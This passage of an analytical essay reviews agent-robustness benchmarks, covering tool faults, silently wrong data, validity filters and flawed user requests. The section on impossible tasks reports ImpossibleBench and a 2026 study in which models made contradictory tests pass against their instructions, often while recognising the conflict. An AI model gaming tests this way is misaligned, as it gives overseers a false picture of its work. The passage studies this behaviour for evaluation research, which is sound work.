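Credential errors lower scores on AgentRobustBench a lot, partly because of how the benchmark scores the model's response. After the injected error, a model gets full marks for making the correct call again and zero for giving up. But the error message reads that the credentials are "invalid or expired". Outside the benchmark, the same call with the same credentials would fail again, so a good agent would stop and tell the user. The benchmark gives that agent zero.

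The objection applies less strongly to two of the other errors. An agent that has exceeded a rate limit should usually wait before it tries again, and a tool whose format has changed will probably return the new format again. An immediate retry clearly makes sense only after a timeout, a server error or a garbled response. For those three, the average drop is about 18 points, compared with 29 for all six.

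Some of these would still count as failures under a fairer rule. In one example, a user gives a banking agent an access token and asks for an account balance. The lookup times out, and the model asks for the token again instead of repeating the call. This model, which has 3 billion parameters, failed 808 of its 1,194 runs with injected runtime errors. It made a wrong call in 428 of those failures and no second call in the other 380. Its failure rate without injected errors was 36%, which would mean about 430 failures in 1,194 runs. The injected errors therefore added about 380 failures, roughly the number of runs in which the model made no second call. This suggests that giving up caused most of the extra failures.

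Longer faults are harder to recover from. The same model recovered from a single timeout in 47.7% of runs, but in 14.6% when the timeout recurred on the model's retries, up to three times in total. Real outages often last longer than one call, so a test that injects a single error may underestimate their effect.

Training also has a large effect. One of the 21 models was trained to imitate error-free examples of tool use. It completed 60% of tasks when no errors occurred, but between 1% and 4% after any of the six runtime errors. A model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results, completed 32% after runtime errors. Its training examples were also error-free, so the lack of errors in the data can't fully explain the first model's drop. But a model that only copies successful runs has little chance to learn what to do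 after a failure.

### How much instructions help

An agent's failure rate after a fault can vary even when its model stays the same. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B extra instructions that listed alternative tools and included estimates, based on earlier runs, of how often tasks had succeeded after each type of error. The instructions also included rules, such as retrying a failed tool at least once and not guessing missing fields before an irreversible action.

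With these instructions, the share of tasks completed under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9%, with no change to the model. The gain was largest for malformed responses, where the share completed rose from 11.5% to 36.8%. The agent's scores on tasks without faults stayed about the same. The researchers updated the estimates after each test task using the benchmark's grade, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. But most of the gain remained when they tested the instructions without these updates on a larger set of tasks.

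Reinforcement learning with injected faults helped less on its own. The trained model completed 26.4% of tasks under faults without the instructions and 40.8% with them. Adding the training to the instructions gained only one point for malformed responses.

The original model averaged 10.3 steps when tools failed and 11.9 when they worked. With instructions to try again, it averaged 12.8. Like the banking agent, it seems to have stopped too early, and the instructions partly corrected this. The shop could easily test the same remedy, but only if its tests include broken responses, because the instructions would appear to make no difference on valid records.

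### Benchmarks that keep only solvable faults

Fault-injection benchmarks can have validity filters too. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to disrupt users' messages and tool responses. They tune the model's instructions to lower a strong reference agent's score as much as possible, but accept a disruption only if the task remains solvable. They give the usual reason for discarding test inputs, that a failure should be due to the agent rather than an impossible task. Bench2Robust's scored test has the same restriction.

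This restriction excludes outages that leave an agent with no way to finish its task. If the shop's order database is down and has no backup, the agent should admit that it can't check the order. The worst response is to invent a status and issue the refund. Neither benchmark tests that situation, so neither can measure how often agents invent an answer when no tool works.

The tuning in AgentNoiseBench has the opposite effect. Because Wang and colleagues look for the disruptions that do the most harm, their results probably overstate the effect of ordinary faults of the same kinds. It is hard to tell whether this outweighs the effect of leaving out outages.

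### Results for stronger models

AgentNoiseBench has the best evidence on strong commercial models. Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, counting some twice because they ran them both with and without extended reasoning. These are results on τ²-bench tasks with reasoning on:

| Model | Score, no faults | Score, tool faults | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73% | 57% | 22% |
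| o3 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 56% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 37% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 31% | 47% |

Every model in the table lost a substantial part of its score, and the largest loss was more than twice the smallest. Qwen3-Max scored highest without faults but still lost over a third of its score with them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models sometimes build elaborate explanations around bad data. But their τ²-bench results for tool faults are more favourable to reasoning. Of the seven models they tested with and without reasoning, five lost a smaller share of their score with it, and the two Gemini models lost about the same share either way. Reasoning gave no consistent advantage on search tasks.

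The tool faults in AgentNoiseBench include false and misleading data as well as visible failures, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of visible faults. AgentNoiseBench reports that failed calls were the most damaging tool fault, with an average score of 31%, and that incomplete responses were milder. It also reports that faults in the middle of a task usually did more harm than faults at the start or end. AgentRobustBench breaks only the first call, so it may underestimate the damage for agents on long tasks.

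GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet date from 2025, and stronger models have replaced both. The results at mild fault rates come from a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and the analysis of giving up comes from one with 3 billion. Such small models may give up far more readily than the one a shop would deploy. The MCP-Atlas results described earlier offer some support for this, since poor recovery caused a much smaller share of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 than for GLM-4.7, which also had the second-largest average drop in Bench2Robust. However, that share also rises when a model makes fewer mistakes of other kinds.

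### Error messages in place of broken data

The word "malformed" is misleading in some of these tests. In AgentRobustBench, the model receives an English sentence explaining that the tool's response could not be parsed, never the broken JSON. In Bench2Robust, the fault may be a message about a parsing failure or garbled output. The 14-point drop in AgentRobustBench is therefore evidence about r_e, the failure rate after a run-time check has replaced bad data with an error message, and not about r_i for an agent that reads the broken record.

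The two rates could differ in either direction. For example, the earlier order record breaks off at `"status": "deliv`. An agent that receives this text can guess that the order was delivered, and may well be right, while an agent that receives only an error message has to look the order up again or stop. Guessing completes more tasks, but it is dangerous if the missing part of the record would have changed the decision.

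The closest evidence on incomplete data comes from Gupta's runs with partial responses, where 78 of 80 succeeded, and from AgentNoiseBench, where incomplete responses had a milder effect. Both tests mix records that no longer parse with records that only lack some data. None of the four benchmarks gives a separate failure rate for agents that read raw, unparseable responses.

### A rough range for the hidden share

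The shop can still start from results for error messages. The share of otherwise achievable tasks that agents failed ranged from about 6%, for o4-mini after one message about unparseable JSON, to roughly 40%, for Qwen3-4B after a fault of any kind. Gupta counted individual errors instead, and those rates fall within this range. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and tool calls failed to recover from 9 of 47 errors (19%), and one that also reflected on its failures didn't recover from 17 of 52 (33%).

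Suppose the shop's agent fails on 5% of valid inputs, and a broken response makes it fail on between 6% and 40% of the tasks it would otherwise complete. Then r_i, its failure rate on broken inputs, is between about 11% and 43%, so the agent handles more than half of them correctly even at the top of the range. If q, the share of inputs in use that would fail the shop's filter, is 2%, the filter hides between 4% and 15% of failures. If q is 20%, it hides between 35% and 68%. The uncertainty about q therefore matters more than the uncertainty about r_i.

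## How agents handle tool responses that are well formed but wrong

Suppose the shop's warehouse system updates late, and a stock lookup returns this record:

`{"item": "kettle", "in_stock": -5}`

The JSON parses and both fields have the right type, so a schema check accepts the record unless the schema sets a minimum of zero. If the same fault produced a 5 when the shelf was empty, no schema would catch it, and the agent might sell a kettle that the shop doesn't have. A schema filter keeps silent faults like these in the test set. The more failures they cause, the weaker the claim that the filter removes "exactly" the cases in which agents break.

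### Visible and silent faults on the same tasks

*When Tools Fail* also uses negative stock counts as an example of a silent fault. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. The researchers ran each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault, for a total of 2,000 test cases. A fault was either visible, such as a server error, or silent, and affected either one call or every call to the chosen tool. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

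ToolMaze has its own validity filter. For each task, a language model chains tools into a workflow, such as looking up Apple's share price and converting it to euros. A model then writes a request that calls for this workflow. Another model infers the tools and the dependencies between them from the request alone. The researchers kept the task only if the result matched the original workflow. The filter removes requests that omit or invent a step, so ToolMaze probably contains few of the vague requests that real customers send. But it runs before any fault is added, so it can't remove faulty responses.

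A model also wrote the silent faults, which came in nine types, including impossible quantities, totals that don't match their lists, and data about the wrong city. The model's instructions required errors that a reader could detect by "common sense or basic logic". This rules out plausible errors, such as an order marked "delivered" instead of "shipped", so ToolMaze is easier than many real situations. The model also had to change values that later tools needed, which makes the faults more harmful than random errors, since random errors often fall in fields the agent never uses. One of the nine types, a response without a critical field such as a confirmation number, might fail a strict schema check.

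The researchers ran the faulty tasks with two prompts. One didn't mention faults. The other warned that tools might fail, told the agent to check that values were reasonable, and told it to stop and explain if no tool could complete a step. An agent recovered if it repeated the call after a temporary fault, switched to another route, or stopped when no route remained. These are the average recovery rates with the warning:

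| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

On average, agents' recovery rate was 37 points lower for silent faults than for visible ones. The gap was smaller for permanent faults because agents recovered from few of those even when they were visible.

Completion rates are stricter, because an agent can recover from a fault and still get another part of the task wrong. These are the results for two of the strongest models:

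| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no warning | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With working tools and no warning, Claude completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 71%. Silent faults therefore reduced the number of tasks Claude completed by more than nine-tenths, and the warning reversed only part of that drop. The warning helped Gemini more. When warned, Gemini did about as well under temporary silent faults as under permanent visible ones.

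The prompt explains some of the low figures. Without the warning, it tells agents to complete every part of the request, but when a permanent fault makes that impossible, ToolMaze counts only stopping as a success. This conflict can't explain the results for temporary silent faults, where repeating the call would have returned the right data. ToolMaze describes using the warning only on tasks with faults, so it doesn't show how often the warning would lead an agent to reject good data.

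Increasing model size alone may not solve the problem. Across the six open models, the trend line shows that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 18 points in completion without faults but only 5 points in recovery. The models came from different developers, so training methods could account for much of this trend.

### Whether agents notice a wrong value

An agent can fail because it doesn't notice a fault or because it notices and responds badly. Kraishan's benchmark, Loud/Quiet, measures the two separately. Kraishan ran six models on 24 multi-turn tasks and injected at most one fault per run. The visible faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The silent fault changed a returned value without changing its format. Another model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

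Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with a visible fault and 58.8% of runs with a silent one. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no fault. If they raised false alarms at the same rate on the altered data, they detected only about 44% of the silent faults, compared with 88% of the visible ones.

Adding one line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result did not improve detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6% in the two Claude models that Kraishan tested with it. ToolMaze's warning helped more, possibly because it was longer, described what bad data looks like and explained what to do about it. ToolMaze's faults were also meant to be obvious, which may also have contributed.

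Extra reasoning didn't help agents notice faults either. Kraishan compared three models with reasoning versions from the same families. The reasoning versions were 9 percentage points less likely to treat a faulty result as a problem, but 10 points more likely to change their next action. They recovered no more often. Most of these runs had visible faults. The comparison also covered only three pairs, so the result may not hold for newer models.

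Missing a fault had little effect on the final score. After a silent fault, 60.4% of runs left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time, so the difference is within ordinary variation. Losing a tool did more harm, cutting the match rate to 39.9%.

This score covers what the agent did to stored data, not what it told the user. If the shop's agent reads a wrong delivery date and passes it to a customer, no record changes and the run counts as recovered. Loud/Quiet can therefore underestimate the harm from silent faults when the agent's answer is what matters.

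A wrong response sometimes contains evidence of its own error. In one scenario from *AgentCheck* (2026), a framework for testing agents under faults, the user asks for India's current population and the agent's tool returns the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents gave the old figure as current, although the response included its year. The other two read the year and found the latest figure. All five agents did worst on scenarios with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. The strongest agent passed 29 of these 40 scenarios and 76 of the other 80, while the weakest passed 13 of the 40 and 64 of the 80.

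### Truncated and empty replies

Missing text can be a silent fault too, since a courier's note that stops after its first sentence is still valid text.

AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the project page of a fault-injection tool, reports that truncated and empty replies did more harm than server errors and timeouts. Agents detected the errors and timeouts and tried again, but incomplete text looked like normal output and passed from one step to the next. Truncation, which cut replies off at 30% of their length, lowered scores the most. Later attempts to identify the fault were correct for truncation only 4.3% of the time.

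AgentChaos puts these faults in the language model's replies to the agent's software, one layer below tool responses, as Woo and colleagues point out. The results apply to tools by analogy, because in both cases one part of a system accepts incomplete text from another. The analogy is closest for agents built as a pipeline, where each stage works on the previous stage's output. One such system's score on a set of short programming problems fell by about 49 percentage points, averaged over the faults. The score of a single agent with tools fell by less than one point on a different benchmark, perhaps because the agent could run its code and detect that something was missing.

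### Recovery from one corrupted result

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that agents usually still reach the correct answer after a tool returns a wrong result. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In each run, they corrupted one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with its tools working normally.

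Across 3,175 runs with three models, agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs the researchers judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. In 54.8% of all judged runs, the agent reached the right answer without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually missed false statements that were fluently written. Apparently an agent can accept a false statement and still find the correct information in the next article it reads.

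By contrast, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested agents that had no other source to check. They asked the agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a count, and faults such as an ignored condition made that count wrong every time the agent asked. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74% of these runs, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 59% to 89%. The version with the highest rate, GPT-5.6 Sol, had answered 98.6% of the questions correctly when the catalogue worked.

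Public research services also return well-formed but wrong responses, like the commercial services described earlier. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research services. Ten ignored at least one name and returned the unfiltered count as a normal result. In one case, the count was 691 times too large.

### Why the results differ

A wrong answer in 12.5% of runs and a wrong answer in 74% are both credible, because the agents faced very different situations.

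The task matters most. HotpotQA's questions are about public facts, so the models may have learned many of the answers in training, but they could not have learned how many records an invented catalogue contains or the status of a particular customer's order. The HotpotQA study also used only questions the agent had already answered correctly, which excludes those on which it was weakest.

A second source of evidence helps protect an agent from wrong tool outputs. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that use tools to answer questions about images. When an agent already had the right answer from the image and a tool then gave a wrong output, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 13.9% of cases (43 of 309). This is close to the 12.5% from the HotpotQA study, although the two settings have little else in common.

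Within ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the warning completed 8% of the tasks with a temporary silent fault when only one route led to the goal, and 51% when the faulty tool had a simple substitute. Without faults, it did slightly better on the single-route tasks. The researchers put the faults in the second group on tools that had substitutes, so the groups may differ in which tools failed as well as in the number of routes.

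Whether a fault persists matters because repeating a call can correct a temporary fault even if the agent hasn't noticed it. Dip and colleagues tried sending every call twice and giving the agent only the second response. On ToolMaze's temporary silent faults, this completed 60% of tasks, against 48% for the method they had designed. On their own catalogue, where the fault never went away, it left 74% of answers wrong. Sending every call twice is also risky when a call changes something. In the ToolMaze runs, it repeated a booking, payment or message more than twice per run.

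Public reports suggest that persistent silent faults are common. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* used a language model to classify issues and code changes from 1,774 server projects. Among 1,939 reports of well-formed but wrong output, the model classified 1,733 faults as permanent and only one as temporary. People rarely report faults that disappear before they look again, so temporary faults must make up a larger share than they do in these reports.

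Which value is wrong also matters. Bench2Robust's silent faults are random and don't target the values later steps need. In its tests, a small model completed more tasks with silent faults than with visible ones, the opposite of ToolMaze's result.

The catalogue is the closer comparison for the shop. An order's status usually comes from one database, the model can't know it from training, and a faulty cache may return the same wrong status all afternoon. The risk is lower if the agent can also check the courier's tracking page.

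### When noticing isn't enough

Dip and colleagues built a check that sends extra queries to detect ignored conditions, which no single response would reveal. Suppose a customer has nine undelivered orders, three of them placed since January. If the database ignores dates, a search for undelivered orders since January returns nine, and so does a search for undelivered orders before January. The two counts should add up to the total of nine but add up to 18, so at least one must be wrong. Even when an agent knows a result is suspect, it may still use it.

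The seven open models still gave a wrong answer in 70% of runs when the software running the agent's tools warned them that a count had failed the check. Also telling them they could answer that the count could not be determined cut this to 18%, and withholding the suspect count cut it to 1.7%. The agents mostly gave no number in these runs, which is the right response when the only source is broken. The shop may therefore need to tell its agent that "I can't confirm that" is an acceptable reply.

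### Which filters keep silent faults

A validity filter can delete a silent fault only if it checks something that reveals the fault. No study appears to have run different filters on the same silent faults, so the entries below are inferences from what each filter checks. The last column applies when the test's designers have a record of the correct data and delete any response that doesn't match it.

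| Wrong response | Schema check | Realism check | Comparison with the correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock count of −5 | Keeps it, unless the schema sets a minimum | Probably deletes it | Deletes it |
| Total of 10 beside a list of two items | Keeps it | Probably deletes it | Deletes it |
| Confirmed booking with no confirmation number | Deletes it if the field is required | Probably deletes it | Deletes it |
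| Courier's note cut off after one sentence | Keeps it | May delete it | Deletes it |
| 2011 census figure returned as the current population | Keeps it | Probably keeps it | Deletes it |
| Shipped order reported as delivered | Keeps it | Keeps it | Deletes it |
| Count that ignores a date condition | Keeps it | Probably keeps it | Deletes it |

Realism checks usually rely on a language model's judgement, so they are most likely to remove errors that a language model can easily detect. The remaining errors are probably ones the agent would also miss. A test with such a filter might therefore overstate how often agents miss silent faults, while leaving out real but odd-looking ones such as the negative stock count.

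A solvability filter keeps a task with a faulty tool response if a second call or another tool would supply the right value. Unless its designers count an honest refusal as a solution, it deletes the task if the only source is permanently wrong, which is the situation in which Dip and colleagues found agents most easily misled. A filter that keeps only tasks another model has completed with the fault in place will delete most silent faults as hard as ToolMaze's, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed fewer than one in ten of those tasks without a warning.

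### What removing the schema filter would reveal

Tool responses that are well formed but wrong may well be more common than malformed ones. The reports from server projects include 2,141 cases of output that was structurally valid but wrong, counting minor mistakes, and 584 cases of output that broke a schema or had the wrong type. These figures count reports and don't measure how often each fault occurs.

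Suppose 2% of the shop's real tool responses are malformed and another 2% are silently wrong. Suppose also that the agent fails on 40% of the malformed responses, 75% of the silently wrong ones and 5% of the rest. Its failure rate is then 7.1%. The schema filter would hide the 11% of failures caused by malformed responses but keep the 21% caused by silently wrong ones.

A validity filter can keep silent faults, which are responses that are well formed but wrong, only if the generator produces them. The shop's generator invents each response, so a record that gives an order's status as "delivered" isn't wrong, because no real order exists to contradict it. The test would therefore miss the failures that silent faults cause, with or without the filter. Switching the filter off would bring back malformed records, which cause about half as many failures as silent faults do in this example.

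To test silent faults, the shop has to decide what the correct data is before introducing an error. It could create an order that has been shipped but not delivered, generate the correct response, and then change the status to "delivered". The oracle can then compare the agent's answer with the correct record. If the shop also wants a realism or consistency check, it should run the check on the correct response before adding the fault. Otherwise, the check might remove the fault before the agent sees it.

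## How agents handle invalid requests and tasks with no solution

A request can be faulty even when every tool works. A customer of the shop may ask for a refund without giving an order number, complain about an order that never existed, or ask the shop to cancel a parcel and also deliver it by Friday. Another may ask for something the agent's tools can't do. The agent should ask for the missing detail, correct the false premise, or stop and explain why it can't proceed. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), which trains models on problems with missing information, also accepts a conditional answer, such as "if you paid by card, the refund will go back to the card". A solvability filter deletes many of these requests because no series of tool calls can complete them as written.

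### Why SWE-bench Verified removed two-thirds of its tasks

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code and writes a fix. Hidden tests, taken from the programmers' own fix, then check whether it works.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the report was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more. In one example, a user reported that a library ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden tests required the fix to display a particular warning, word for word, that was not in the report, so an agent could fully repair the fault and still fail.

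Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the SWE-bench tasks they reviewed as too vague and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified contains fewer long tasks, which explains part of the rise. But average scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

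If GPT-4o solved 16% of all tasks and 33.2% of those that survived the filter, it solved about 8% of the removed ones, which account for about three-quarters of its failures. This rough estimate assumes that the 500 tasks are typical of all the survivors. A schema check would hide a far smaller share of failures in most of the examples above. However, many of the hidden failures give no information about GPT-4o, because the tests might have rejected a correct fix. OpenAI was right to remove such tasks for measuring coding skill, although it calls its filter "overzealous" and must have removed some good tasks too.

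### What the filter missed

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI no longer reports scores on it. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required details missing from the report. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%.

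Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the report didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had reached 80.3% on the 731 public tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken ones. This doesn't prove that the models had memorized answers, since some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

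### Tasks made impossible on purpose

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models unsolvable tasks, so a model that passes one has done something other than solve it. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. If the specification asks for a function that recognizes prime numbers, for example, an altered test might require it to reject 7. The altered test replaces the original in "one-off" tasks, while "conflicting" tasks keep both, so the tests also contradict each other.

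The agents could read the tests, and their instructions told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore means the agent broke its instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting versions and o3 passed 49%. Pass rates were generally lower on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

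ImpossibleBench also has a validity filter, but it removes tasks that can be solved rather than tasks that can't. For each altered SWE-bench task, Zhong and colleagues ran the project's original fix and a fix that changed nothing, and deleted the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

Pass rates depend heavily on what the agent is told. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the instructions were already strict, letting agents hand the task to a human cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Permission to give no answer had a similar effect in the faulty-catalogue tests described earlier.

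A newer experiment shows large differences between current models. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with one test that contradicts the specification. Each model made 120 attempts, some under pressure, such as criticism for repeated failure.

| Model | Attempts that broke the instructions | Of these, reports that clearly explained the conflict |
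|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. In 97% of the attempts where the other models broke the instructions, they recognized the conflict in their reasoning. Kimi K3 usually told the user about the conflict, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained it clearly.

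The instructions were partly responsible. Agents were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. After Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority and that agents could report a conflict, no model broke the instructions in 280 attempts. The percentages in the table therefore measure what each model does when the priority is unclear, and they may not predict what it does when the priority is clear. GPT-5 did break clear instructions on the SWE-bench tasks, but those tasks are much larger and GPT-5 is an older model.

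### The same defect as noise and as instrument

A test that rejects correct code adds noise to a measurement of how well an agent writes code, so OpenAI was right to remove tasks with such tests. Zhong and colleagues were also right to create such tasks, because they wanted to measure whether an agent follows its instructions when it can't succeed.

ImpossibleBench works because the agent can see the conflict between the specification and the tests, the designers know which test is wrong, and a pass counts against the agent. Restoring the tasks that SWE-bench discarded would not create a similar benchmark. SWE-bench hides its tests, so an agent cannot notice that one is unfair, and it has no one to report the problem to.

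The vague reports are easier to reuse because the agent can see that they are vague. *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?* (2025) uses the 1,699 reviewed tasks, with the developers' ratings, to test whether models can reject reports that are too vague to act on. Most models could not do so reliably. *Asking What Matters* (2026) starts from the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept and uses GPT-5 to remove details from each report in three different ways. The researchers therefore know what is missing from each of the 1,500 resulting vague reports, which they would not know for most of the tasks OpenAI discarded.

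### Which flaws in a request matter

Real users often send flawed requests. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 1,000 conversations from a public collection of chats with language models. It labeled 22.6% as containing a flaw or difficult behaviour, and missing details were the most common problem. These were general chats and only one model labeled them, so the figure may not apply to a shop. But 22.6% is well above the 0.1% to 5% assumed earlier for malformed tool responses.

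Yang and colleagues then built RUT-Bench, which has 234 tasks in 59 simulated environments. Each task comes in seven versions, one with a clear, cooperative user and six with a difficult one. They tested 19 models. The best, GPT-5.4, completed 37.3% of all versions, and almost every model did worse with difficult users. These are the averages for five leading commercial models:

| User's behaviour | Tasks completed | Loss compared with a clear request |
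|---|---|---|
| Clear and cooperative | 42.9% | – |
| Switches between goals | 39.3% | 8.4% |
| Impatient or hostile | 38.1% | 11.1% |
| Gives irrelevant information | 35.9% | 16.3% |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 33.7% | 21.5% |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 31.8% | 25.9% |
| Leaves out details | 23.5% | 45.2% |

Rudeness and changes of subject have little effect on agents' performance. Typing errors and rewording also have little effect, lowering scores on AgentRobustBench by less than 5 points on average. A filter that deletes badly spelled or rude requests therefore hides few failures. Performance suffers more when a flaw removes or falsifies something the agent needs in order to act.

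RUT-Bench may exaggerate the harm from missing details, because it gives no credit for asking about them. The researchers checked that an agent could work out everything it needed from the conversation, and had a model write the users' messages in advance. A run succeeds only if the agent makes the necessary tool calls and produces the right result. An agent that cautiously asks for an order number may therefore fail, though a real customer would have answered.

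Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested agents that could ask. They took 300 programming and database tasks and put three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions into each. An agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question was about one of these problems. The table gives the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three tries:

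| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drops are so large partly because an agent has to resolve every problem in a task to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the problems in the database tasks, but a task contains nearly four on average. Another reason is that Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models almost never passed without asking. Even so, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14% of the problems in the database tasks, so it usually went ahead on a guess.

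The share of failures that a filter on requests would hide differs widely between the two benchmarks. If 22.6% of requests are flawed, as in the chat logs, RUT-Bench's averages for commercial models imply that flawed requests would cause about 25% of all failures. That is hardly more than their share of requests, because the agents already fail on more than half of the clear ones. With Claude Opus 4.6's results on HiL-Bench's database tasks, flawed requests would cause about two-thirds of failures. The shop's figure probably lies between these, and will be nearer the higher one if the agent is good at routine requests and customers often leave out things it can't look up.

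### Noticing a gap and acting on it

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. Models trained to reason at length wrote two to four times as much about these as about complete problems, but often still gave an answer. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer or asked for more information in only 16.5% of cases, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o, which lacks that training. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so in 55.7%, so the training doesn't always do harm. The reasoning models often noticed the missing number early but kept going, doubting themselves and guessing what the user had meant.

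In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and two models trained to reason declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. All these models are now old. Training can apparently reduce the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports gains from rewarding models for reasoning more economically.

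Invented details are harder to catch than missing ones, just as silent faults in tool data are harder to catch than visible ones. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported statements to mathematics problems. When a question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for a total in dollars, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the same model multiplied and answered $42. Across four small models, invented details that could be used in the calculation lowered the objection rate by 8 to 30 percentage points.

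Accepting the price may be reasonable, since people often pose hypothetical questions and nothing in the instructions forbade it. Whether the shop's agent should accept a customer's premise depends on its subject. The agent can take a customer's word that a kettle arrived broken, but if it accepts "given that your policy allows refunds for a year", it lets the customer set the shop's refund policy.

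### The Berkeley leaderboard's invalid cases

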